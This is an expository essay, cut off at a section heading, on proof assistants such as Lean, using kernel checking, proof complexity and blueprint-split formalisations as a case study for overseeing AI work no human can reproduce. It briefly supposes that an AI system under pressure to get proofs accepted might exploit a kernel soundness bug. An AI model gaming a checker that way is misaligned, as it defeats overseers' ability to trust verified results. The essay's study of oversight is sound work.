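# Proof assistants and the separation of mathematical insight from step-by-step checking

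## What a proof assistant does, and the question it raises about oversight

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking every step of each proof. The result is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do the checking by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer the practical choice. Mathematicians have produced formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres and, in 2026, Fermat's Last Theorem.

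In those cases, human experts found the proof first and the machine then confirmed it. On 20 November 2026, however, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers consisted of 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge had said openly that he was publishing before he had mastered the mathematics around the proof. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof extremely likely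 to be correct and added that no human understood it yet.

The people who certified the proof were its overseers, because they had to accept or reject work that none of them could have produced. A referee normally reads an argument until they are convinced or find an error. Nobody could do that here, yet the overseers reached a confident verdict within a day.

People who supervise AI systems increasingly face the same problem. Much of the training of AI models relies on human judgement of their outputs, and Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, points out in Asterisk that this scales only so far. The supply of human judges is limited, and models that imitate them assess correct reasoning imperfectly. Many proposals for overseeing stronger systems therefore split a large task into small questions that a limited judge can answer without seeing the whole. Critics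 reply that the insight behind difficult work comes from talent and long learning and can't be split this way. Mathematics is a useful place to examine this dispute because people already rely on small checks there.

### The parts of a proof assistant

Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, is also a general-purpose programming language. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and a non-profit has developed it since 2023, according to Lean FRO's *About* page. Rocq, called Coq until recently, has been under development since 1984, and its users formalised the four-colour theorem with it in 2005. Isabelle dates from 1986 and has been used more for proving that software behaves as intended.

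Newcomers tend to confuse proof assistants with other mathematical software. Rothgang (2026) explains in *Introduction to Mathlib* that LaTeX typesets mathematics without checking it, and that Mathematica performs computations but people do not build proofs in it. Lean is not an AI system either, although people can use AI to write Lean code.

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
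theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces a natural number n and, after the second colon, gives the statement 0 + n = n. Everything after `by` is the proof script.

Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. So n + 0 = n is true by definition, but 0 + n = n has to be proved, even though it may look obvious. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, uses this pair of equations to show the level of detail at which a proof assistant works.

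The proof uses induction. It shows that the claim holds for 0, and that if it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1. For 0, the claim is 0 + 0 = 0, which `rfl` (short for reflexivity) proves from the definition of addition. The last line of the script assumes 0 + k = k, named `ih` for "induction hypothesis", and must prove 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The command `rw` rewrites the left side twice, first using a library lemma about regrouping sums to turn 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, then using `ih` to replace 0 + k with k. Both sides are then the same. If `ih` were missing from that line, Lean would stop with an error and display the equation still to prove.

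The commands `induction`, `rfl` and `rw` are tactics, which are programs that build proofs. A tactic can be as simple as `rfl`, or it can search through thousands of lemmas. Either way, it produces part of one long expression, called the proof term, in which every step of the argument is explicit. For the theorem above, the proof term applies the principle of induction to a proof for 0 and a function that turns any proof for k into a proof for k + 1.

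The proof term then goes to the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logical language. In that language, a form of dependent type theory, every expression has a type, much as values in a programming language have types such as "integer" or "text". A mathematical statement is itself a type, and its members are its proofs. To check `zero_plus`, the kernel works out the type of the proof term, part by part, and accepts the theorem if that type agrees with the statement 0 + n = n. It uses the same few rules for every proof, whatever the area of mathematics or the difficulty of the theorem.

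In Lean, a chain of justifications ends at the definitions, the rules of the logic and the axioms, which are statements that users may cite without proof. Lean supplies three standard axioms. Roughly, they are that two statements which imply each other are equal, that equivalent objects become equal when grouped into classes, and that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes the three as known to be consistent. Users can add their own axioms, and a false one would let them prove anything, so Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on.

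Almost every unfinished Lean project relies on one extra axiom, `sorryAx`. The beginner's tutorial *The Math Is Haunted*, on the site overreacted, opens with the theorem that 2 = 2 and gives as its entire proof the word `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles the file with a warning and records that the theorem depends on `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to the Lean manual. The placeholder is useful during a project because a mathematician can mark a lemma `sorry` and check whether the rest of the argument works before proving the lemma. A theorem is not proved until every `sorry` it depends on has been replaced with a proof.

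Most people writing proofs in Lean import mathlib, its shared library of checked definitions and theorems, rather than building up from the axioms. Rothgang's figures for August 2026 are 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors. The library is separate from the kernel, so the kernel stays small as the library grows. Exported as raw proofs, the complete library fills 5.9 gigabytes, and the fastest program on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, accepts all of it in 63 seconds. Every mathlib theorem comes with a proof that anyone can check again. The definitions need careful human review, because a wrong definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and mathlib has 60 reviewers to examine what contributors submit.

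### Why nobody has to trust the program that finds the proof

Proof assistants are large programs, but most of their code does not have to be trusted. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* that if faulty automation builds an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel's verdict depends on the statement, the proof term, and the definitions and earlier theorems that these cite. The kernel applies the same check whether the proof term came from a buggy tactic, a student's lucky guess or an AI system's thousandth attempt.

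This is why AI systems and proof assistants work so well together. An AI model can propose more derivations than any person could write out, though most may be wrong. As Coretto describes the process, the kernel rejects each candidate that fails, and the error message guides the next attempt. A model that is right once in a thousand tries is still useful if each wrong answer uses only a little computing time.

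Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that using one computer to check another sounds circular, but answers that the two programs are very different. An AI model is statistical and fuzzy, while the kernel applies fixed rules literally, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. This answer is good but incomplete, because Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and an AI system under pressure to produce accepted proofs might find another. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, takes a middle position in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes that Lean code carries an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI system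 wrote it.

Even a flawless kernel certifies only that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses in the statement. Avigad and colleagues, for example, used Lean to verify part of a system that the company StarkWare uses to certify that a computation ran to completion. They did not model the code that gathers data from the system's various components, so their theorem assumes that this code is correct. The kernel does not check whether such hypotheses are true, so a reader has to notice them and decide whether to believe them.

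### Insight and local verification

The kernel separates insight from local verification. Insight is the idea that makes a proof possible and that the rules of logic do not supply, such as a witness (an object with the required properties), a lemma worth proving on the way, or a new definition. Local verification means checking each step of an argument by fixed rules, using only that step and whatever it cites. In `zero_plus`, the only insight is the small one of using induction, and the rest is local verification.

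The difference in difficulty can be enormous. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and settled whether the first law implies the second for all 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws. Showing that one law does not imply another requires a counterexample, which is a set with an operation ◇ that obeys the first law and breaks the second. Routine computer searches found most of these counterexamples. Perhaps two dozen cases needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months to find and formalise. The Lean proof of that case is just over 4,000 lines long. Lean checked it by the same rules as the millions of easy cases, and human moderators did not have to review the contributions one by one.

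Local verification is also stricter than ordinary mathematical reading. For example, the dominated convergence theorem allows one to exchange a limit and an integral under certain conditions. A statistician writes "by dominated convergence" without stopping to prove that those conditions hold. Coretto shows that in Lean the same citation requires four separate proofs: that each function in the sequence is measurable, that some bounding function has a finite integral, that this function bounds the whole sequence, and that the sequence converges. If one is missing, the compiler indicates which, without using the larger argument.

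The checker must be given the products of insight, such as a counterexample or the quantity to induct on. Checking them does not require an explanation of how anyone thought of them, or the years of learning that led to them. This works because mathematicians can fix the rules in advance and state the claim exactly. It is much less clear whether other kinds of work allow either.

### What the overseer has to do

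An overseer with an unfamiliar proof has five jobs, and the kernel does the central part of only one of them, the third.

1. Get the idea into checkable form. The overseer, or whoever submits the work, has to write the argument out in the formal language, including everything that experts leave unsaid. Coretto did this for five classical results in statistics and needed 32 conditions with mathematical content. The textbooks and papers stated 22 and took 9 for granted. The last was a gap in a familiar step, for which a repair already existed.

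2. Check the statement. Avigad and colleagues imagine a library with a wrong definition of integer multiplication. The theorem that x times y equals y times x could then pass the kernel and tell us nothing about multiplication. If "multiplication" always returned zero, for instance, the proof would be trivial. For the Riemann hypothesis this job was lighter than usual, because mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted.

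3. Run the checker. This takes more than looking at a block of code. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* ask whether the whole project compiles, whether the build includes the file with the main theorem at all, and whether the proof uses only the standard axioms.

4. Relate the result to the written argument. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard's blog that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is an intermediate corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise. A reader who saw "comes with Lean code" and stopped there would have believed the wrong thing.

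5. Judge whether it was worth proving. The kernel accepts 2 = 2 as readily as it accepts the Riemann hypothesis. An AI system can produce correct theorems by the thousand, and somebody still has to decide which of them deserve anyone's attention.

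## How an idea becomes steps that can be checked one at a time

Before a kernel can check an argument, someone has to express the insight in the formal language. The insight is often a very small part of the finished file, perhaps one number or one line of a definition. Common forms of insight are a witness, a strengthened claim and a new notion, and each has a textbook example small enough to follow in full.

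### A witness: the factors of 2^67 − 1

In 1644 Marin Mersenne, a French friar, included 2^67 − 1 in a list of prime numbers. Édouard Lucas found in 1876 that it is not prime, using a test that detects a composite number without producing its factors. Nobody knew the factors until 1903, when the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

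As the story goes, Cole had spent three years of Sundays on the search. Checking the result takes one multiplication. In Lean, the theorem and its proof fit on two lines:

```lean
theorem factors_67 : ∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 2^67 - 1 :=
  ⟨193707721, 761838257287, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The first line states that there are natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 2^67 − 1. The second line supplies the two numbers and uses the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` to construct a proof of each condition. The only insight in the proof is the two numbers. If either number had one wrong digit, the last `norm_num` would fail.

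The blog post *Trapdoor Functions and Prime Insights* uses factorisation as a model of insight in general. Given the product of two large primes, finding either prime seems hard, but anyone who has one of them can get the other with a single division. Cryptographers rely on such problems being hard but have not proved that they are.

### A strengthened claim: a sum that stays below 2

Let S(n) be the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². The claim is that S(n) is less than 2 for every n. This is true by a wide margin, since S(n) never exceeds 1.645.

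The obvious proof by induction fails. Suppose S(n) < 2. Since S(n + 1) = S(n) + 1/(n + 1)², we can conclude only that S(n + 1) < 2 + 1/(n + 1)². The assumption allows S(n) to be 1.9999999, in which case adding the next term might bring the sum to 2 or more.

The remedy is to prove more than the problem asks for, namely that S(n) is at most 2 − 1/n. For n = 1 both sides equal 1. For the induction step, assume S(n) ≤ 2 − 1/n. Then

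S(n + 1) ≤ 2 − 1/n + 1/(n + 1)².

We want the right side to be at most 2 − 1/(n + 1). Rearranged, that means

1/(n + 1)² ≤ 1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)),

which holds because n(n + 1) is smaller than (n + 1)². So the stronger claim is true for every n, and the original one follows because 2 − 1/n is below 2.

A stronger claim can be easier to prove by induction, because the claim is also what you get to assume at each step. But some stronger claims don't work. "At most 2 − 1/n²" is also true and would also settle the problem, but its induction step fails at n = 3, where the assumption only guarantees that the next sum is at most about 1.951 and the claim requires at most 1.9375. Nothing in the rules of induction determines whether to try 1/n or 1/n². Once someone has written 1/n, a machine can check the remaining line of algebra.

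### A new notion: colouring the chessboard

Remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the 62 squares that remain?

Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

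The question would make just as much sense on a board without colours, so the colouring is something the solver adds. In a proof assistant it becomes a definition, such as one that gives the square in row i and column j the colour "even" or "odd" according to i + j. The kernel then has to check three routine facts: neighbouring squares get different colours, there are 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and a covering would require these counts to be equal.

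The puzzle is hard to solve without the colouring. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed it in 1964 as a "tough nut" for automatic provers, and later work made the difficulty precise for resolution, a proof system on which many automatic solvers rely. Heule, Kiesl and Biere describe the usual encoding in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*. It has one true-or-false variable for each possible position of a domino, and a set of clauses requires that exactly one domino covers each square. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Resolution has a single main rule, which derives "B or not C" from "A or B" and "not A or not C", for example. A proof that no covering exists is a chain of such derivations that ends in the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

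Every step of such a proof is easy to check, but there are far too many steps. Dantchev and Riis proved in *"Planar" tautologies, hard for Resolution* that any resolution proof for a board of 2n × 2n squares has size 2^Ω(n). This means that, for some constant c > 0 and all large n, the proof has size at least 2^(cn), a lower bound that doubles each time the board's width grows by a fixed amount. Mikhail Alekhnovich independently proved a weaker bound, 2^Ω(√n), in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (2004).

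Dantchev and Riis treat a proof as a game. An Adversary falsely claims to have a domino covering of the board. A Prover asks about one domino position at a time, may forget earlier answers to save memory, and wins once the remembered answers contradict one of the clauses. A resolution proof corresponds to a winning strategy for the Prover, written out as a list of situations and moves. The Adversary can keep moving the flaw in the covering to a part of the board that the Prover's questions have not yet settled, so at some point the Prover has to remember a number of answers proportional to n. Because the Adversary picks the local patterns at random beforehand, a strategy that works against all of them needs an exponentially long list.

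Solvers run into this limit in practice. A 2018 competition included boards from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, and according to Heule and colleagues, no solver finished the two largest within 5,000 seconds.

Heule and colleagues found another short argument, which doesn't use the colouring. If a covering has two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, they fill a 2 × 2 block that two vertical dominoes could fill instead. So if any covering exists, there is also one without such a pair, and the solver can add a clause forbidding the pair everywhere. Forbidding one more pattern in the same way leaves so few possibilities that an ordinary solver can complete the proof. The proof for a 50 × 50 board took about a second to produce.

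These extra clauses do not follow from the original ones, so resolution cannot derive them. Adding them requires a proof system with a rule for "without loss of generality". The colouring, like any insight, shortens a proof only if the proof system can express it. Heule and colleagues note that a simplified encoding based on the colours would still be hard for resolution, but easy for a system that can add inequalities.

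### What lemmas are worth

The formula 2 − 1/n does not appear in the claim that S(n) is below 2, nor do the colours in the question about dominoes. In logic, the cut rule lets a proof bring in such outside material by establishing a lemma, using it, and then leaving it out of the conclusion.

The sequent calculus is a standard system for first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists" applied to objects). Pudlak (1998) points out in *The Lengths of Proofs* that cut is its only rule in which part of the premises disappears from the conclusion, leaving aside the particular objects a proof refers to. Someone who works backwards from a theorem can therefore read off what the other rules require, but has to think of the lemma used in a cut. They also have to find the objects, as Cole had to find his factors. This distinction is about as close as proof theory gets to identifying where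 a proof requires insight.

Surprisingly, proofs can do without lemmas altogether. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that the sequent calculus proves the same theorems without the cut rule as with it. But removing lemmas makes proofs longer, partly because of repetition. A proof that uses a lemma twice now has to prove it twice, and if the proof of that lemma used another lemma twice, the other lemma has to be proved four times. Removing lemmas that begin "for every x there exists a y" lengthens proofs much more. Pudlak states the exact result that no fixed number of iterated exponentials bounds the growth. Bounds such as 2^n and 2^(2^n) are too small, as is a tower of exponentials of any other height chosen in advance.

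*Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem* (Statman, 1979) and *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) both establish lower bounds of this kind. Orevkov gives numbers for a series of formulas built from a relation P(x, y, z), which can be read as "x + 2^y = z". On this reading, the premises are that one can always add 1 and that adding 2^y twice is the same as adding 2^(y+1). The conclusion of each formula is that a certain tower of 2s exists, and the towers get taller along the series.

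With lemmas, proof length grows only in proportion to a formula's position in the series. Formula 6 has a proof of 253 lines, while a resolution proof without lemmas needs at least 10^19200 clauses. The short proofs are possible because a lemma can establish a fact such as "2^y can be added to any number" once, and later steps can reuse it, whereas a prover without lemmas has to reach the number in small steps.

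Logicians built these formulas to show the worst case. Removing the lemmas from an ordinary textbook proof may lengthen it much less. Still, the possible increase in length is why mathematicians spend so much effort on finding the right intermediate statement. It is also why some authors, including Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest measuring a concept's worth partly by how much it shortens proofs.

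### Boolos's curious inference

Sometimes no lemma in the original language is good enough. The philosopher George Boolos gave the best-known example in the 1987 paper "A Curious Inference", which Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, restates and checks by machine. It has five premises, given here in ordinary arithmetical notation:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
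3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. The number 1 has the property D.
5. If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D.

Most people see at once that this is right. D holds for 1, and whenever it holds for a number, it holds for the next, so it holds for every positive whole number, including f(5, 5). But f grows very fast. The premises imply that f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

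In first-order logic, one cannot reason from these premises about the notion "every positive whole number". The straightforward derivation starts at 1 and applies premise 5 repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos proved that in an ordinary textbook system of first-order logic, even the shortest derivation of the conclusion contains at least f(4, 4) symbols. A proof therefore exists mathematically, but it is too long for any person or machine to write down.

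Second-order logic also allows statements about all properties, or equivalently about all sets, which makes a proof of about a page possible. A set is called inductive if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. N is the smallest inductive set. The main step is to show that if n and x are in N, then so is f(n, x).

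To prove this, call n good if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. The number 1 is good because f(1, 1) is 2, each further value is 2 more than the last, and adding 2 to a member of N gives another member of N. Now suppose n is good. Then f(n + 1, 1) is 2, which is in N. If f(n + 1, x) is in N, then so is f(n + 1, x + 1), because premise 3 makes it equal to f(n, f(n + 1, x)) and n is good. So n + 1 is good. The good numbers therefore form an inductive set, so everything in N is good. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5). By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D also form an inductive set, so they include all of N, and f(5, 5) has property D.

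Ketland's version splits this argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle verifies each one quickly. The proof never calculates f(5, 5) and doesn't depend on its size.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, explain why first-order lemmas cannot shorten the proof in the same way. The lemma needed makes a claim about all properties, which first-order logic cannot express. This matters when choosing a proof assistant. Lean and Isabelle both allow quantification over properties, so their users can write the short proof.

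*Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of the short proof is insight, using automatic provers for higher-order logic, which are search programs rather than language models. Given only Boolos's premises, the provers failed. The researchers then added two definitions by hand, one for "inductive" and one for "f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set". The prover E then found a proof in 13.8 seconds, discovering the lemmas itself. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, E needed a fraction of a second. The idea a person had to supply was therefore a definition of about one line. The provers did not come up with it because their designers had built them largely to avoid introducing outside material. This keeps the search manageable but also rules out the short proofs.

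The same effect occurs in examples less exotic than Boolos's function. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives the everyday example of a street with 99 houses and 100 residents, each living in exactly one house, so that at least two residents share a house. Anyone who can count can see that this inference is valid, but its shortest derivation in first-order logic without numbers or sets, using a separate variable for each person and house, probably runs to more than 10^8 symbols. Kurt Gödel had described the general phenomenon in 1936. Moving to the next higher order of logic shortens infinitely many proofs, and for any computable function, some proofs shrink by more than that function.

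### Checking against searching

These examples suggest that checking is easy and finding is hard. Complexity theory makes the contrast exact, although the word "easy" needs some care.

Quick checking is part of what logicians mean by a proof. Pudlak requires that a computer be able to decide in polynomial time whether a given text is a proof of a given formula. (In interactive proofs, where the checker can question the prover, it may need to read only a few randomly chosen bits.) For the usual step-by-step systems, the time is roughly proportional to the length of the fully written proof, since the checker goes through the steps once and compares each with whatever it cites. That length has to include any calculation the proof leaves to the checker. A Lean proof, for example, can consist of the single word `rfl` and still require the kernel to carry out a long calculation.

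Checking is therefore fast only relative to the length of the proof. For the 50 × 50 chessboard, Heule and colleagues first had to convert their proof into a more elementary format, which turned 91,665 steps into 18.8 million. A formally verified checker then took about 28 minutes to confirm a proof that had taken one second to generate.

Finding a proof is a different kind of problem from checking one. Suppose we ask whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. We can check a proposed proof quickly, so this question is in the class of problems called NP. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. ("Fast" here means in time polynomial in n and in the length of the statement.) To see why, take the statement "there are truth values for these variables that satisfy all these constraints". If such values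 exist, they give a short proof. If none exist, a sound system has no proof of the statement. So a fast method for telling whether short proofs exist would also solve any puzzle of this type quickly.

The limit on a proof's length has to count symbols rather than lines, because a single line may contain a formula of any size. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) mentions a formalisation of first-order logic for which no algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof within a given number of lines.

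Unless P = NP, no method finds short proofs efficiently in every case. This limit concerns the worst case, so a person or an AI system could still do very well on the theorems that mathematicians care about. But it does make success by blind enumeration implausible. Barkeshli and colleagues give what they call a silly example, which starts with ten true statements and, in each round, joins every pair from the previous round with "and". The number of statements grows from 10 to 100, 10,000, 100 million and, after the fourth round, 10^16. All of these statements are provable, but hardly any are worth reading.

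Finding a proof is even harder without a limit on its length, because no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If there were such a function, a computer could decide whether any statement of first-order logic is provable by working out the bound, listing every text up to that length and checking whether any of them is a proof of the statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every statement.

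An overseer who can check proofs easily may still have no proof to check. Some truths have no short proof, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some truths of arithmetic have no proof at all in a given consistent system of the usual kind. Short proofs may be lacking even in propositional logic, where statements are built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a truth table can settle each one. Pudlak recounts a theorem of Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow that some proof system gives every propositional truth a proof of polynomial length if and only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

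It is also very hard to show that a particular theorem has no short proof. In 1998, Pudlak noted that researchers could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements or for weak proof systems. Their methods were far from showing, for example, that the four-colour theorem has no short proof from the usual axioms of set theory. So the overseer learns little when nobody produces a proof. The statement may be false, its proof may be too long to write, or nobody may have thought of the right definition yet.

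### What the file leaves out

The two-line Lean proof about 2^67 − 1 contains Cole's factors but not the search for them. Number theory narrows that search, because any prime factor of 2^67 − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134. This rules out more than 99% of candidates, and the smaller factor is 134 × 1,445,580 + 1. The file leaves out this reasoning and the failed candidates because the proof doesn't need them.

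The bound 2 − 1/n can also be explained by comparing the sum with a simpler one. For k of at least 2, the term 1/k² is smaller than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. When we add these differences from k = 2 to n, everything cancels except 1 − 1/n, and the first term of the original sum contributes another 1. Readers can be equally certain of the theorem from the induction proof, but this argument also lets them see where the bound comes from, so they could adapt it to other sums.

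Keer (2017), in *Two types of mathematician, yet again*, discusses two proofs that the educator Seymour Papert used to show this difference. Both prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, and both begin by supposing that it equals p/q in lowest terms, so that p² = 2q². One then shows step by step that p must be even, so q must be even too, which means the fraction was not in lowest terms. The other factors each side into primes. A square contains every prime an even number of times, so p² has an even number of 2s and 2q² has an odd number. Keer finds that when one thinks of the equation this way, one simply sees that it is wrong. A proof assistant's kernel would accept either proof.

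Asking the person who found the proof to write down the missing part works only up to a point. Keer describes a distinction, taken from popular writing on creativity, between people who solve problems by steps they can later reconstruct and people to whom the answer simply occurs. Most mathematicians presumably do some of both, and when an answer simply occurs to them, they may have no record of how they found it, even in memory.

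Sometimes a reader can recover a reason from the proof itself. Heule and colleagues found their domino argument while looking through proofs that an experimental solver had generated. They noticed clauses with only two parts because these were so short. Each came with a rearrangement of dominoes that justified it, and from these rearrangements they worked out the general pattern.

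## Splitting the formalisation among people and programs who do not hold the whole idea

Formalising a long research proof can produce thousands of lemmas. Few people know all the mathematics in such a proof, and fewer also know Lean. Teams therefore divide the work using a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits the proof into small lemmas and shows which ones depend on which.

### How a blueprint divides a proof

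A short proof that Hao Huang published in 2019 is a good example. Each corner of an n-dimensional cube can be written as a string of n bits, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in exactly one bit. Huang proved that if you choose more than half of the corners, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. This settled the sensitivity conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science.

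The insight is a matrix, A_n, with a row and a column for every corner. Its entries are 1 or −1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, with the signs arranged so that A_n times itself is n times the identity matrix. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, split the rest of the proof into three main lemmas about eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors:

- Spectrum lemma: half of the 2^n eigenvalues of A_n are √n and the other half are −√n.
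- Deletion lemma: if you delete k rows of a symmetric matrix and the k matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
- Neighbour lemma: if a symmetric matrix has entries 0, 1 and −1, and they are nonzero only between neighbours in some graph, then some point of the graph has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

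Choose 2^(n−1) + 1 corners and delete the rows and columns of the other 2^(n−1) − 1 from A_n. By the deletion lemma, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the 2^(n−1)th largest eigenvalue of A_n, which is √n by the spectrum lemma. Some chosen corner therefore has at least √n chosen neighbours, by the neighbour lemma.

To split up a formalisation, a team states each lemma in Lean with `sorry` as its proof, then writes the short argument that derives the theorem from the lemmas. If Lean accepts that argument, the lemmas are enough to prove the theorem, though some of them may still be false. Contributors then pick lemmas and replace each `sorry` with a proof or, if the lemma is too hard, with a derivation from smaller lemmas, until no `sorry` is left and the kernel has checked every piece.

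The deletion lemma is a standard fact about matrices, known as Cauchy's interlacing theorem, so someone can prove it without knowing that the project is about cubes. The proof of the neighbour lemma takes a few lines, starting from the row where an eigenvector has its largest entry. Neither lemma involves the signs in A_n, which were the hard part to think of.

Mathematicians have always split proofs into lemmas, but lemmas on paper are less self-contained than they look. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe how authors cite "the proof of" a lemma when its statement is too weak, or rely on an assumption made at the start of a chapter. In Lean, the formal statement has to include every assumption, and later arguments can use only the statement, because Lean retains nothing from a finished proof except that it is valid.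 Lean also rules out circular arguments, whereas someone reading "we will prove this in section 5" in a paper has to check that section 5 doesn't depend on the result at hand.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was the best-known test of this way of working before it included AI systems. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, and Dustin Clausen had been developing a replacement for topological spaces, one of the basic notions of modern mathematics. Whether the replacement could handle analysis over the real numbers depended on a single theorem. The theorem is that, for certain pairs of algebraic objects, the groups Ext^i computed from each pair are zero for all i ≥ 1.

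Scholze was 99.9% sure of the theorem but thought that this was not enough. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and he believed that nobody else had dared to look at its details. Study groups around the world had worked through the new theory but stopped before this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without examining its proof, so an error could go unnoticed. He also knew that he could be persuasive when wrong. He had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution in selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of a major conjecture that turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

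Johan Commelin, who later led the formalisation, hesitated for a different reason. He told Quanta (2021) that he feared spending two years on the proof only to hear that everyone already knew it was right because Scholze had proved it. He asked Scholze to vouch for the work publicly, and Scholze posted his challenge on Kevin Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020.

By 20 January 2021, Commelin, Adam Topaz and Buzzard had formalised the statement of a first target, Theorem 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes. Commelin wrote in the chat thread *liquid tensor experiment* (2021) that the work fell into two independent strands. In June 2021, the team announced a proof of the central part, a mixture of Theorems 9.4 and 9.5.

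The remaining half needed a lot of general theory, including a definition of Ext that covered Scholze's objects. Commelin and Topaz explain that a team can declare such an object with `sorry` as its definition and add a few unproved lemmas about how it should behave. Other people can start using it the same day. Midway through the project, the team had to extend Ext from single objects to complexes of them. Proofs that used only the listed properties could still work after a change like this, and Lean flagged the ones that broke.

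The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update shows how the contributors divided the work. Filippo Nuccio formalised the results on spaces of measures, Andrew Yang worked on the homotopy theory of complexes, and Riccardo Brasca and Topaz proved the snake lemma, a basic tool for relating sequences of groups. The team finished on 14 July 2022, a little over 19 months after the challenge. The community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) credits 16 people besides Commelin and Topaz with formalising, six with technical help, and Scholze with mathematical support throughout.

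According to Commelin and Topaz, a contributor no longer had to remember, or even understand, the context of the project, and could choose targets in their own field. Even Scholze, in a June 2021 post that Commelin and Topaz quote, recalled being "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'" when he was looking for the proof, and he thought that readers had the same problem. He also said that the project had taught him why his argument worked. The team had to formalise some convex geometry, which made him see that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers.

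### Three weeks, and 22 million questions

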